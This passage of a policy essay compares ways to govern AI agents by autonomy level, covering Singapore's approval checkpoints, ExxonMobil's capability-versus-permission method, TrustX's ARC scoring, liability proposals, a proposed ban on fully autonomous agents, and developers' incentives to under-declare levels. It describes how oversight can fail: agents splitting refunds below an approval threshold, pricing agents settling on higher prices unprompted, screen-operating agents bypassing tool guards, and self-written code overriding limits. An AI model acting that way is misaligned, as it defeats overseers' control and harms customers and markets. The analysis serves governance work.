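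Singapore launched its framework in Davos on 22 January 2026. MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the official announcement from the Ministry of Digital Development and Information, describes it as guidance for organisations, which should define "significant checkpoints at which human approval is required". IMDA published a revised version on 20 May, after feedback from more than 60 companies, and updated it on 5 June. It suggests four kinds of checkpoint:

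| Kind of checkpoint | Examples |
|---|---|
| High-stakes actions | Editing sensitive data, or a final decision in health care or law |
| Irreversible actions | Permanently deleting data, sending messages, making payments |
| Unusual behaviour | Using a database outside the agent's job, or choosing a delivery route twice the median length |
| Limits set by the user | Any purchase above an amount that the user chooses |

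In Session A, only the email and the deletion would clearly need a checkpoint. IMDA also recommends blocking an action if its approver is unreachable. This guards against agents that carry on after a delay, like the AutoGen ones.

Neither country's document is yet a trigger in the strict sense. Singapore's is voluntary, and China's leaves the most important part, the three lists, for somebody to write. Singapore's is more specific and so of more immediate use to a company. It comes with case studies, including one from Dayos, a company that uses an agent for its own IT support. Dayos sorted its support tickets by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether human review was realistic:

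- For about 60% of tickets, such as password resets, the agent proposes a solution and the employee who raised the ticket confirms it. No engineer takes part, but a reviewer audits a selection every two weeks.
- For about 30%, such as repairing a failed connection between two systems, the agent makes a diagnosis and an engineer approves the repair.
- For the remaining 10%, such as security changes, the agent does nothing.

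One agent therefore works at three different levels on the same morning, and Dayos loses nothing by never giving it an overall grade.

### Clearer checkpoints, and what slips between them

Regulators can apply rules about single actions more consistently than autonomy levels. Two reviewers could argue about whether a user is a "consultant" or an "approver", but they are much less likely to disagree about whether an agent paid a supplier without anyone's permission, especially if they can refuse permission and see whether the agent pays anyway. Such rules also apply in every mode. A rule that a person must approve every deletion of a live database holds whether the user is in auto mode, in manual mode or away.

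It can still be difficult to say what the action is. Anthropic gives the example of uploading code, which is routine if the code goes to the team's private store and a leak if it goes to a public one. The command may look almost the same in both cases, so Anthropic's automated check also covers the destination. Agents that operate a computer through its screen are harder to cover. IMDA points out that they can do anything a person could do with a computer and a browser, without specially defined tools. Such an agent only clicks and types, so it can easily bypass a guard on a payment tool.

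A more serious weakness is that harm can build up from actions that are each too small to need approval. Suppose an agent must ask before making any refund above $500. It could make 400 refunds of $490, a total of $196,000, without ever asking. This could happen because it misunderstood the company's returns policy, even if it wasn't trying to avoid the rule. Errors can also spread from one step to the next. In an example from IMDA, an agent invents an inventory figure, then orders far too much or too little in later steps based on it. Each order might look normal to whoever approved it.

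Sometimes agents at different companies take the small steps. IMDA describes pricing agents that watch one another's prices and settle on higher ones without being told to collude. No single price change would justify a checkpoint, as with the rent-setting algorithm that worried Chan and colleagues. Grading whole agents doesn't solve this either, because each agent could have a manager who supervises it closely and is happy with the higher prices.

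Capping the running total would deal with some of these cases. Terminal 3, a data-privacy company in Hong Kong, has a payroll agent with a ceiling on the whole monthly transfer. Before each run, a human resources director approves the ceiling, which is set at basic salaries plus a margin, and hardware blocks anything above it. An agent that slightly overpaid every employee might pass every individual check, but the ceiling would limit the total overpayment to the margin. A refund agent could have a similar limit of, say, $5,000 a day, shared with any sub-agents it creates.

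A total works only for harm that people can count, such as money, records or messages. It wouldn't catch an agent that made 30 changes to a program that were each reasonable but together created a security hole. Someone would have to review the finished program or the whole session to find the hole. IMDA's checkpoint for unusual behaviour might help if the pattern looked odd, but a series of ordinary edits wouldn't trigger it.

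A level for the whole agent can help a company decide how thoroughly to review the agent before anyone uses it. MSD, a pharmaceutical company with 75,000 employees, sorts its agents into five levels of agency, which take account of their permissions, the data they use and how closely people oversee them. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle get an impact assessment, and those at higher levels may need technical review and testing. MSD is also building software to enforce its policies while agents run, and won't enable the higher levels until that software is in place. A company that grades an agent for this kind of review should use the highest level that users can reach by changing the settings, because they may be able to raise the level just by pressing Shift+Tab.

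## What a higher level should require, and what else should count

MSD has good reason to consider more than oversight when it grades its agents, because autonomy alone predicts harm poorly. An agent that updates patients' records can be far more dangerous than a service that reminds staff about meetings, even if a nurse checks every change to the records and the reminder service runs for years with nobody watching it.

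The expected harm from a single action is roughly

*e* × *u* × *s*

where *e* is the chance that the action contains an error, *u* is the chance that nobody catches the error in time, and *s* is the cost of an uncaught error. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Reminder service, unsupervised | Records agent, supervised | Records agent, unsupervised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error rate (*e*) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
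| Chance an error goes uncaught (*u*) | 100% | 20% | 100% |
| Cost of an uncaught error (*s*) | $5 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| Expected harm per action | $0.05 | $40 | $200 |

On these figures, the supervised records agent does 800 times as much expected harm per action as the unsupervised reminder service. The nurse could bring it down to the same level only by missing no more than one error in 4,000. Few reviewers are that good, and the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved 86% of the dangerous commands they saw. (Anthropic's usage data contain a similar mismatch, with meeting reminders scoring much higher on autonomy than on risk.)

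Supervision still matters a lot for any one agent. Removing the nurse, for example, makes the records agent five times as dangerous. A company can therefore reasonably use autonomy levels to compare two versions of the same deployment, but they are a poor guide for a regulator comparing agents that do different jobs.

The number of actions also matters. A reminder service that sent a million messages a day would cause $50,000 of expected harm, more than a records agent would cause by making 1,000 supervised changes. Higher autonomy tends to increase the number of actions because no person has to keep up with the agent.

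### Capability as a ceiling

One way to bring in other factors is to score capability separately and use a risk review to decide how much autonomy to allow. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes such a method, written for use at ExxonMobil. The method gives each system a capability level from C1 to C5 and an allowed autonomy level from A1 to A5.

| Level | What the system can do (C) | What it may do (A) |
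|---|---|---|
| 1 | Return a result when called, such as a label for an image | Carry out one limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Reason well enough to advise people | Give advice, while people carry out every action |
| 3 | Plan and use tools to finish a task that a person has defined | Carry out several steps under supervision, with approval, a way to undo them or some other protection |
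| 4 | Work out and complete an open-ended job from a goal | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, with nobody approving the steps |
| 5 | Run, monitor and adapt a whole operation | Make decisions under a policy that people set in advance |

Reviewers first assess capability, which sets the highest autonomy level a system can be given, so a C4 system can't go above A4. They then ask whether the risk at that level is acceptable, considering the possible impact, whether anyone can reverse the actions, who is accountable and what safeguards exist. If it isn't, they lower the level and ask again. A system that is too risky even at A1 has to go back for redesign.

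Zheng and colleagues start with the risk and the safeguards and derive the level from them. This reverses the usual order of a trigger, in which the level determines the safeguards, as in the rule "outside testing from Level 4."

Their main example is a deployed system that repairs gaps in ExxonMobil's drilling data. When an engineer asks it to "find and fix data gaps", a supervising agent has one sub-agent find the gaps, another read the job logs for the cause, and a third start a job that fills in the missing data. Each sub-agent is only C3, but together they plan and complete a whole task, so the reviewers rated the system C4.

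ExxonMobil runs the data-repair system at A3. A person approves the consequential actions because an unsupervised repair job could corrupt other data that depends on it, introduce errors that nobody notices or waste a lot of computing power. The reviewers were willing to go as high as A3 because engineers can check the results against the original data and undo a bad repair. If the reviewers became less confident, they could lower the system to A2 without reassessing its capability, and it would then only recommend repairs.

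ExxonMobil's other example, a system that helps engineers who review about 20,000 field reports a year, is more restricted. The reviewers rated it C3 but allowed it only to advise (A2). Its conclusions are hard to check against an independent source, and an engineer can't undo a wrong choice of equipment once the equipment is down a well.

The ceiling would stop a company from releasing a weak agent with no supervision, like the one that ruined 60 of every 100 invoices in the earlier example. But it would also restrict the reminder service. Simple software that returns a result when called is C1, so the ceiling would hold it to A1, where a person has to start every task. Zheng and colleagues say that a less capable system may sometimes deserve more freedom within a narrow scope, yet their ceiling leaves little room for that. The bottom of the A scale is also out of order, because an A1 system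 carries out small tasks while an A2 system only gives advice.

The method depends mostly on whether the risk is acceptable, which ExxonMobil judges using its existing risk questionnaire and trained advisers. Another company could follow the same steps and reach a different level. Zheng and colleagues report no error rates from either deployment and leave variation in reviewers' judgements to future work. Their examples show that a large company can use the method, but do not yet show that it prevents harm.

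### Whether more factors blur the threshold

Under TrustX's ARC framework, assessors score an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including how reversible its actions are, how sensitive its data is, and its "blast radius", meaning how many people a failure could affect. A 3 on any dimension puts the agent in the high-risk tier.

Under this rule, apart from the autonomy level, the agent's highest score determines the tier. Liu and colleagues also calculate an average, and an average of 1.5 or more means at least medium risk. But the average never changes the result, because an agent can't average 1.5 without scoring at least one 2, which is already enough for medium risk.

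Even the autonomy level makes little difference. Autonomy is one of the twelve dimensions, and an agent with no real-time oversight scores 3 on it, so a Level 5 agent would almost always be high-risk on that score alone. An agent at Level 3 or 4 would normally score at least 2, since only agents that need a person for every action score 1.

The extra factors make the threshold much easier to cross, although "any score of 3" is still a sharp rule. If an agent had a 10% chance of a 3 on each of the 12 dimensions, and the scores were independent, it would have a 72% chance of landing in the top tier (1 − 0.9¹² ≈ 0.72). In Liu and colleagues' illustrations, four of seven types of agent are high-risk and none is low-risk. Even a tool that only suggests the next line of code is rated medium.

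Adding factors also gives assessors more judgements to disagree about. Liu and colleagues put a typical decision-support system, at autonomy Level 1 or 2, in the high-risk tier because it may handle regulated medical or financial data. They put a typical payment agent, at Level 3, in the medium tier. They describe such agents as carrying out purchases and payments, but they gave the payment agent a 1 for action authority, which their scoring guide reserves for agents that only read or advise. Full authority over transactions scores a 3 in the guide, so an assessor who followed it literally could put the same agent in the top tier.

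Liu and colleagues anticipate the complaint that ARC is too strict. They answer that no number of low scores should make up for a single high one, and that spotting a serious problem early gives developers time to build protections. Averaging would be worse, because a developer could offset irreversible actions with low scores for memory and data. But using only the highest score ignores how an agent's properties combine to cause harm. Sensitive data are a smaller worry in a system that can't send them anywhere, and a lack of supervision hardly matters for an agent that only adds numbers.

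A duty could instead apply only when an agent meets two conditions, for instance that it can cause severe or irreversible harm and that it can act without a person's approval. The unsupervised records agent would meet both conditions, while the reminder service would meet only the second. The duty would not cover the supervised records agent, so a rule-maker would need a separate duty for severe actions that people approve, such as a test of whether the reviewers notice errors.

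### Making an agent earn each level

A duty probably does the most good when it replaces a check that the agent no longer faces. Suppose a company stops approving its agent's refunds below $100. A daily limit on the total refunded, an automated check of each refund and a weekly audit of a sample would each replace part of that review, but a longer form to fill in before launch would not.

In *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents*, Cheng, Cheng and Siu (2026) would make reliability the condition for each increase in autonomy. Agents would start by making recommendations, then share the planning and the work with people. Next they would do limited tasks alone under human review, and finally they would act within written policies that auditors can check. At every stage, the company would record what the agent did and why, set rules for when it must consult a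 person, and be able to reverse a change.

This is sensible, but Cheng and colleagues don't say how reliable an agent has to be at each step. They illustrate the framework with a customer-service email agent and present no results from real use. Human approvals would also be weak evidence of reliability, since reviewers tire. A company would do better to have someone check a random sample of outcomes, and to include some work the agent should have refused.

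### Moving liability from user to developer

A higher level could also change who pays for harm. Soder, Smakman and colleagues argue this in *An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025), a policy brief from the European think tank Interface. They borrow from the legal protection the United Kingdom gives people in self-driving cars.

Their argument starts from the idea that the law should hold responsible whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. As an agent becomes more autonomous, its user has fewer chances to prevent harm, but the developer still decides what the agent can access, when it asks for help and how people can stop it. Liability should therefore shift towards the developer, which would then have a financial reason to build approval steps, activity logs and emergency stops.

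Two legal standards could apply. Under negligence, a person is liable for harm they could have foreseen and would have prevented by taking reasonable care. Under strict liability, a person has to pay even if they were careful, as a dog's owner may after a bite. Soder and colleagues think negligence suits most agents, with more expected of developers at higher levels, but that strict liability might suit Level 5, and perhaps Level 4 if the built-in checks are weak. Soder and colleagues would often hold everyone on the developer's side jointly responsible, so a victim doesn't have to work out whether the fault lay in the model or in the software around it. Insurers could pay victims promptly and then recover the money from whoever was responsible.

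The brief is unclear about where responsibility would begin to shift away from users. In its summary, the shift starts at Levels 3 and 4, but in the main text users remain liable up to Level 3. Many agents in everyday use are around Level 3, so this difference could determine who pays in a large share of cases.

The most serious objection is moral hazard, which Soder and colleagues raise themselves. If less control always meant less liability, people could deploy very autonomous agents carelessly and leave developers liable. The proposal is particularly vulnerable to this because users often choose the level. Someone who switches off Claude Code's permission prompts, for example, has chosen to have less control.

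Soder and colleagues respond that neither side should escape liability completely. Users would still have to take care in choosing an agent, deciding where to use it and overseeing it. They add that British cars need official authorisation before they may drive themselves, whereas no authority vouches for AI agents in this way, so users have less reason to assume an agent is safe. This is a good answer, but it means a court can't determine liability from the level alone and has to ask who chose the level and whether the choice was reasonable. Much of the responsibility would fall on a developer who sold an agent with no means of intervention, or on a customer who disabled a working approval step.

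### Banning the highest level

Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* that agents at the top level should not be built at all. They define a fully autonomous agent as one that can write and run its own code "beyond predefined constraints".

The argument has three main premises:

- The more control people give up to an agent, the greater the risk to people.
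- An agent that can write and run any code may be able to override the limits that people have set for it.
- Agents that remain partly under human control offer a better balance of benefits and risks, and full autonomy has no clear benefit of its own.

To support the first premise, Mitchell and colleagues reviewed research, product descriptions, surveys and news reports, and considered how autonomy affects 14 values. They concluded that risks to safety, privacy and security grow with autonomy, while efficiency and helpfulness could improve or suffer. They also recall that in 1980 American computers falsely reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles, and people averted disaster by comparing different warning systems. Their review explains how harm could increase, but doesn't measure how often it happens or how steeply it rises.

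Even a steady rise in risk wouldn't justify a ban at one particular level. That would require a change at the highest level, which the second premise is meant to identify. Mitchell and colleagues argue that at lower levels, developers control the code an agent can use and can block dangerous functions, but once an agent writes its own code, it can create security breaches they didn't foresee.

The strongest objection is that the harm an agent's code can do depends on where it runs. An agent free to write any code can do very little damage on a sealed-off computer with no internet access and no valuable data, while an agent limited to ready-made tools could empty a bank account if one of them makes payments. Feng and colleagues make an exception for closed environments for this reason. They also point out that users can add errors to complex work, which challenges the claim that full autonomy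 has no benefit. Mitchell and colleagues could fairly reply that environments believed to be closed sometimes turn out to be open, as happened in Anthropic's cybersecurity tests.

The scope of the ban is uncertain too. The definition covers only code that goes beyond set constraints, but the accompanying scale puts any agent that "creates & executes new code" at the top level. Under that scale, the ban would cover ordinary coding agents, including those that ask permission before each command. It would also cover eight of the ten AutoGen applications that Cihon and colleagues inspected. Other writers use "full autonomy" differently. *AI Agents and Hard Choices* (2025) describes papers that oppose it in the sense of AI setting or changing its own objectives, which an agent can write code without doing.

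Mitchell and colleagues also answer people who want fully autonomous AI. Some hope it would help explain human intelligence or compensate for human error. Others expect artificial general intelligence to be fully autonomous and to help with problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over a system that advanced. Their proposal would therefore limit how much control developers hand over to a model, but not how capable it may become.

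### Companies' thresholds for capability

The leading AI companies' safety frameworks rely mainly on capability. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, lists four "capability or usage" thresholds. Two concern help with making chemical or biological weapons. Another concerns AI that could automate or dramatically speed up research in fields such as weapons development and AI itself. For AI research, Anthropic would consider this threshold met if its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. It would also consider it met if AI progress doubled in speed, or was expected to, and automation was plausibly a major cause. None of these three thresholds depends on how often a customer's agent asks for approval.

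The remaining threshold depends partly on how people use a model. It covers AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have extensive access to sensitive assets and a moderate capacity for autonomous action and deception. The same model could therefore be below this threshold in one organisation and above it in another. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the danger as an "autonomy threat model", although the threshold contains no scale of autonomy.

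Another part of the policy comes closer to an autonomy trigger. Anthropic has to include in its regular risk reports any internal model that it is using for "large-scale, fully autonomous research". This duty depends on how a model is used, so a model could come under it without becoming more capable. But the trigger has only one level, and Anthropic itself decides whether a model has reached it.

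The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, in December 2023, tracked "model autonomy" as a separate risk. The April 2025 revision dropped that category, set thresholds for capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, and left long-range autonomy as a subject for research. Google DeepMind's framework uses "critical capability levels". Feng and colleagues wrote in 2025 that DeepMind and Anthropic both judged risk partly by whether a model could autonomously complete certain long tasks, such as AI research.

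Capability thresholds also have measurement problems. In a history of its policy, Anthropic (2026) says that in February it judged Claude Opus 4.6 to be below the threshold it then used for AI research. It conceded that it was becoming harder to be confident that a model had not crossed the threshold, and that this required more subjective judgement than it would like. The current policy calls for a strong argument that the risks are under control and puts less emphasis on fixed tests. This adapts better to new evidence, but Anthropic admits that companies may disagree about what makes an argument strong.

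Feng and colleagues' objection about the two money-earning agents applies to these thresholds too. If a test records only whether an agent succeeds alone, the agent that stops for an easy approval fails and doesn't count towards the threshold.

The objection applies most clearly to finished products. Evaluators who want to know a model's capability should remove the permission prompts before testing it, and then the prompts can't hide anything. Where the prompts have to stay, evaluators could approve every request and see what the agent achieves. This would show how much an attacker could do with it, since an attacker would approve every request too.

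### What current laws tie to autonomy

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as one "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but this phrase doesn't create a scale. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on the definition treat it as a minimum, which excludes systems that work only under full manual control. Any system with some independence meets this part of the definition, whether it is a simple recommendation tool or an unsupervised purchasing agent.

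The Act's heavier duties depend mainly on factors other than autonomy. Soder and colleagues explain that it treats certain uses, such as hiring and law enforcement, as high-risk and regulates general-purpose models according to their capabilities, with training compute as a rough measure. An agent that only ranks job applicants could therefore face stricter rules than one that manages a company's files without supervision. Liu and colleagues think the Act doesn't consider agents because it came too early, but Soder and colleagues expect the rules for general-purpose models to cover agents at least partly.

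Article 14 does tie one of the Act's duties to the degree of autonomy. It requires human oversight of a high-risk system to be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use", so more autonomy should mean stronger oversight. But the Act has no numbered levels of autonomy and no point at which a particular safeguard becomes compulsory. Providers have to judge what is proportionate, and regulators may later disagree. The Commission may also consider a general-purpose model's autonomy when deciding whether it poses a systemic risk, alongside factors such as its number of users.

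Cheng and colleagues find the same gap in the AI Act, the voluntary risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, and the international management standard ISO/IEC 42001. All three set useful general requirements, but none gives companies a single method for controlling an agent as its autonomy increases.

Congress has passed no law on frontier AI, so the main binding American rules come from the states. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, companies' safety frameworks helped shape California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. Unsurprisingly, given that influence, the California law uses compute and company size to decide who must comply. Autonomy appears in its definition of catastrophic risk, which includes a model carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision". Developers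 must plan for that possibility, but the law doesn't distinguish between degrees of oversight, and it leaves open whether a person who approves everything without reading it provides meaningful oversight.

None of these laws requires a safeguard at a numbered level of autonomy. The Chinese and Singaporean documents don't either, because they focus on particular decisions and actions.

### Rewards for declaring a lower level

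If a future law did attach heavy duties to a level, developers would have a reason to declare the level just below it, as Tesla arguably has with Level 2. Suppose the duties at Level 5 cost *D*, a regulator detects a false declaration with probability *q*, and the fine is *F*. A developer that cares only about money gains from declaring Level 4 whenever

*D* > *q* × *F*

If the duties cost $50,000, the chance of detection is 5% and the fine is $500,000, the expected fine is $25,000, so the developer can expect to save money by making a false declaration. The regulator would have to double the fine or the chance of detection just to make the developer indifferent.

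A developer can also lower the level honestly, by changing the product. Soder and colleagues count this as an advantage of their proposal. If Level 5 agents faced a stricter standard of care, developers might prefer to build agents at Level 3 or 4 that have real control points, such as a user's approval for each payment. This would be good if users read the requests. But the easiest way to leave Level 5 is to add an approval button that everybody clicks. The declared level is then accurate, though the risk has hardly changed. A regulator can discourage this by testing the control, for example by planting bad requests and counting how many users refuse them.

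Whether people have a reason to overstate or understate a level depends on what the level is for. At ExxonMobil, a high capability level allows a team to let its system do more, so a team that wants more freedom has a reason to overstate capability. If a higher autonomy level imposes duties, developers have a reason to understate autonomy. A company that used one number for both purposes would give its staff reasons to both inflate and lower it.

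Liability has an advantage here because, after an accident, the developer wants to show that the user was in control and the user wants to show the opposite. Each has a reason to look for evidence against the other's account, which is why Soder and colleagues want agents' decisions and handovers logged. When a company fills in ARC for its own agent and picks the level itself, there is no opposing party to challenge its answer.

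Smaller steps would also weaken the temptation to declare too low a level. If the $50,000 of duties were spread evenly, with $12,500 added at each level from 2 to 5, declaring one level too low would save $12,500, less than the expected fine of $25,000. A developer could still save the full $50,000 by declaring Level 1, but an agent that works all night without consulting anyone would be hard to pass off as one that acts only on command.
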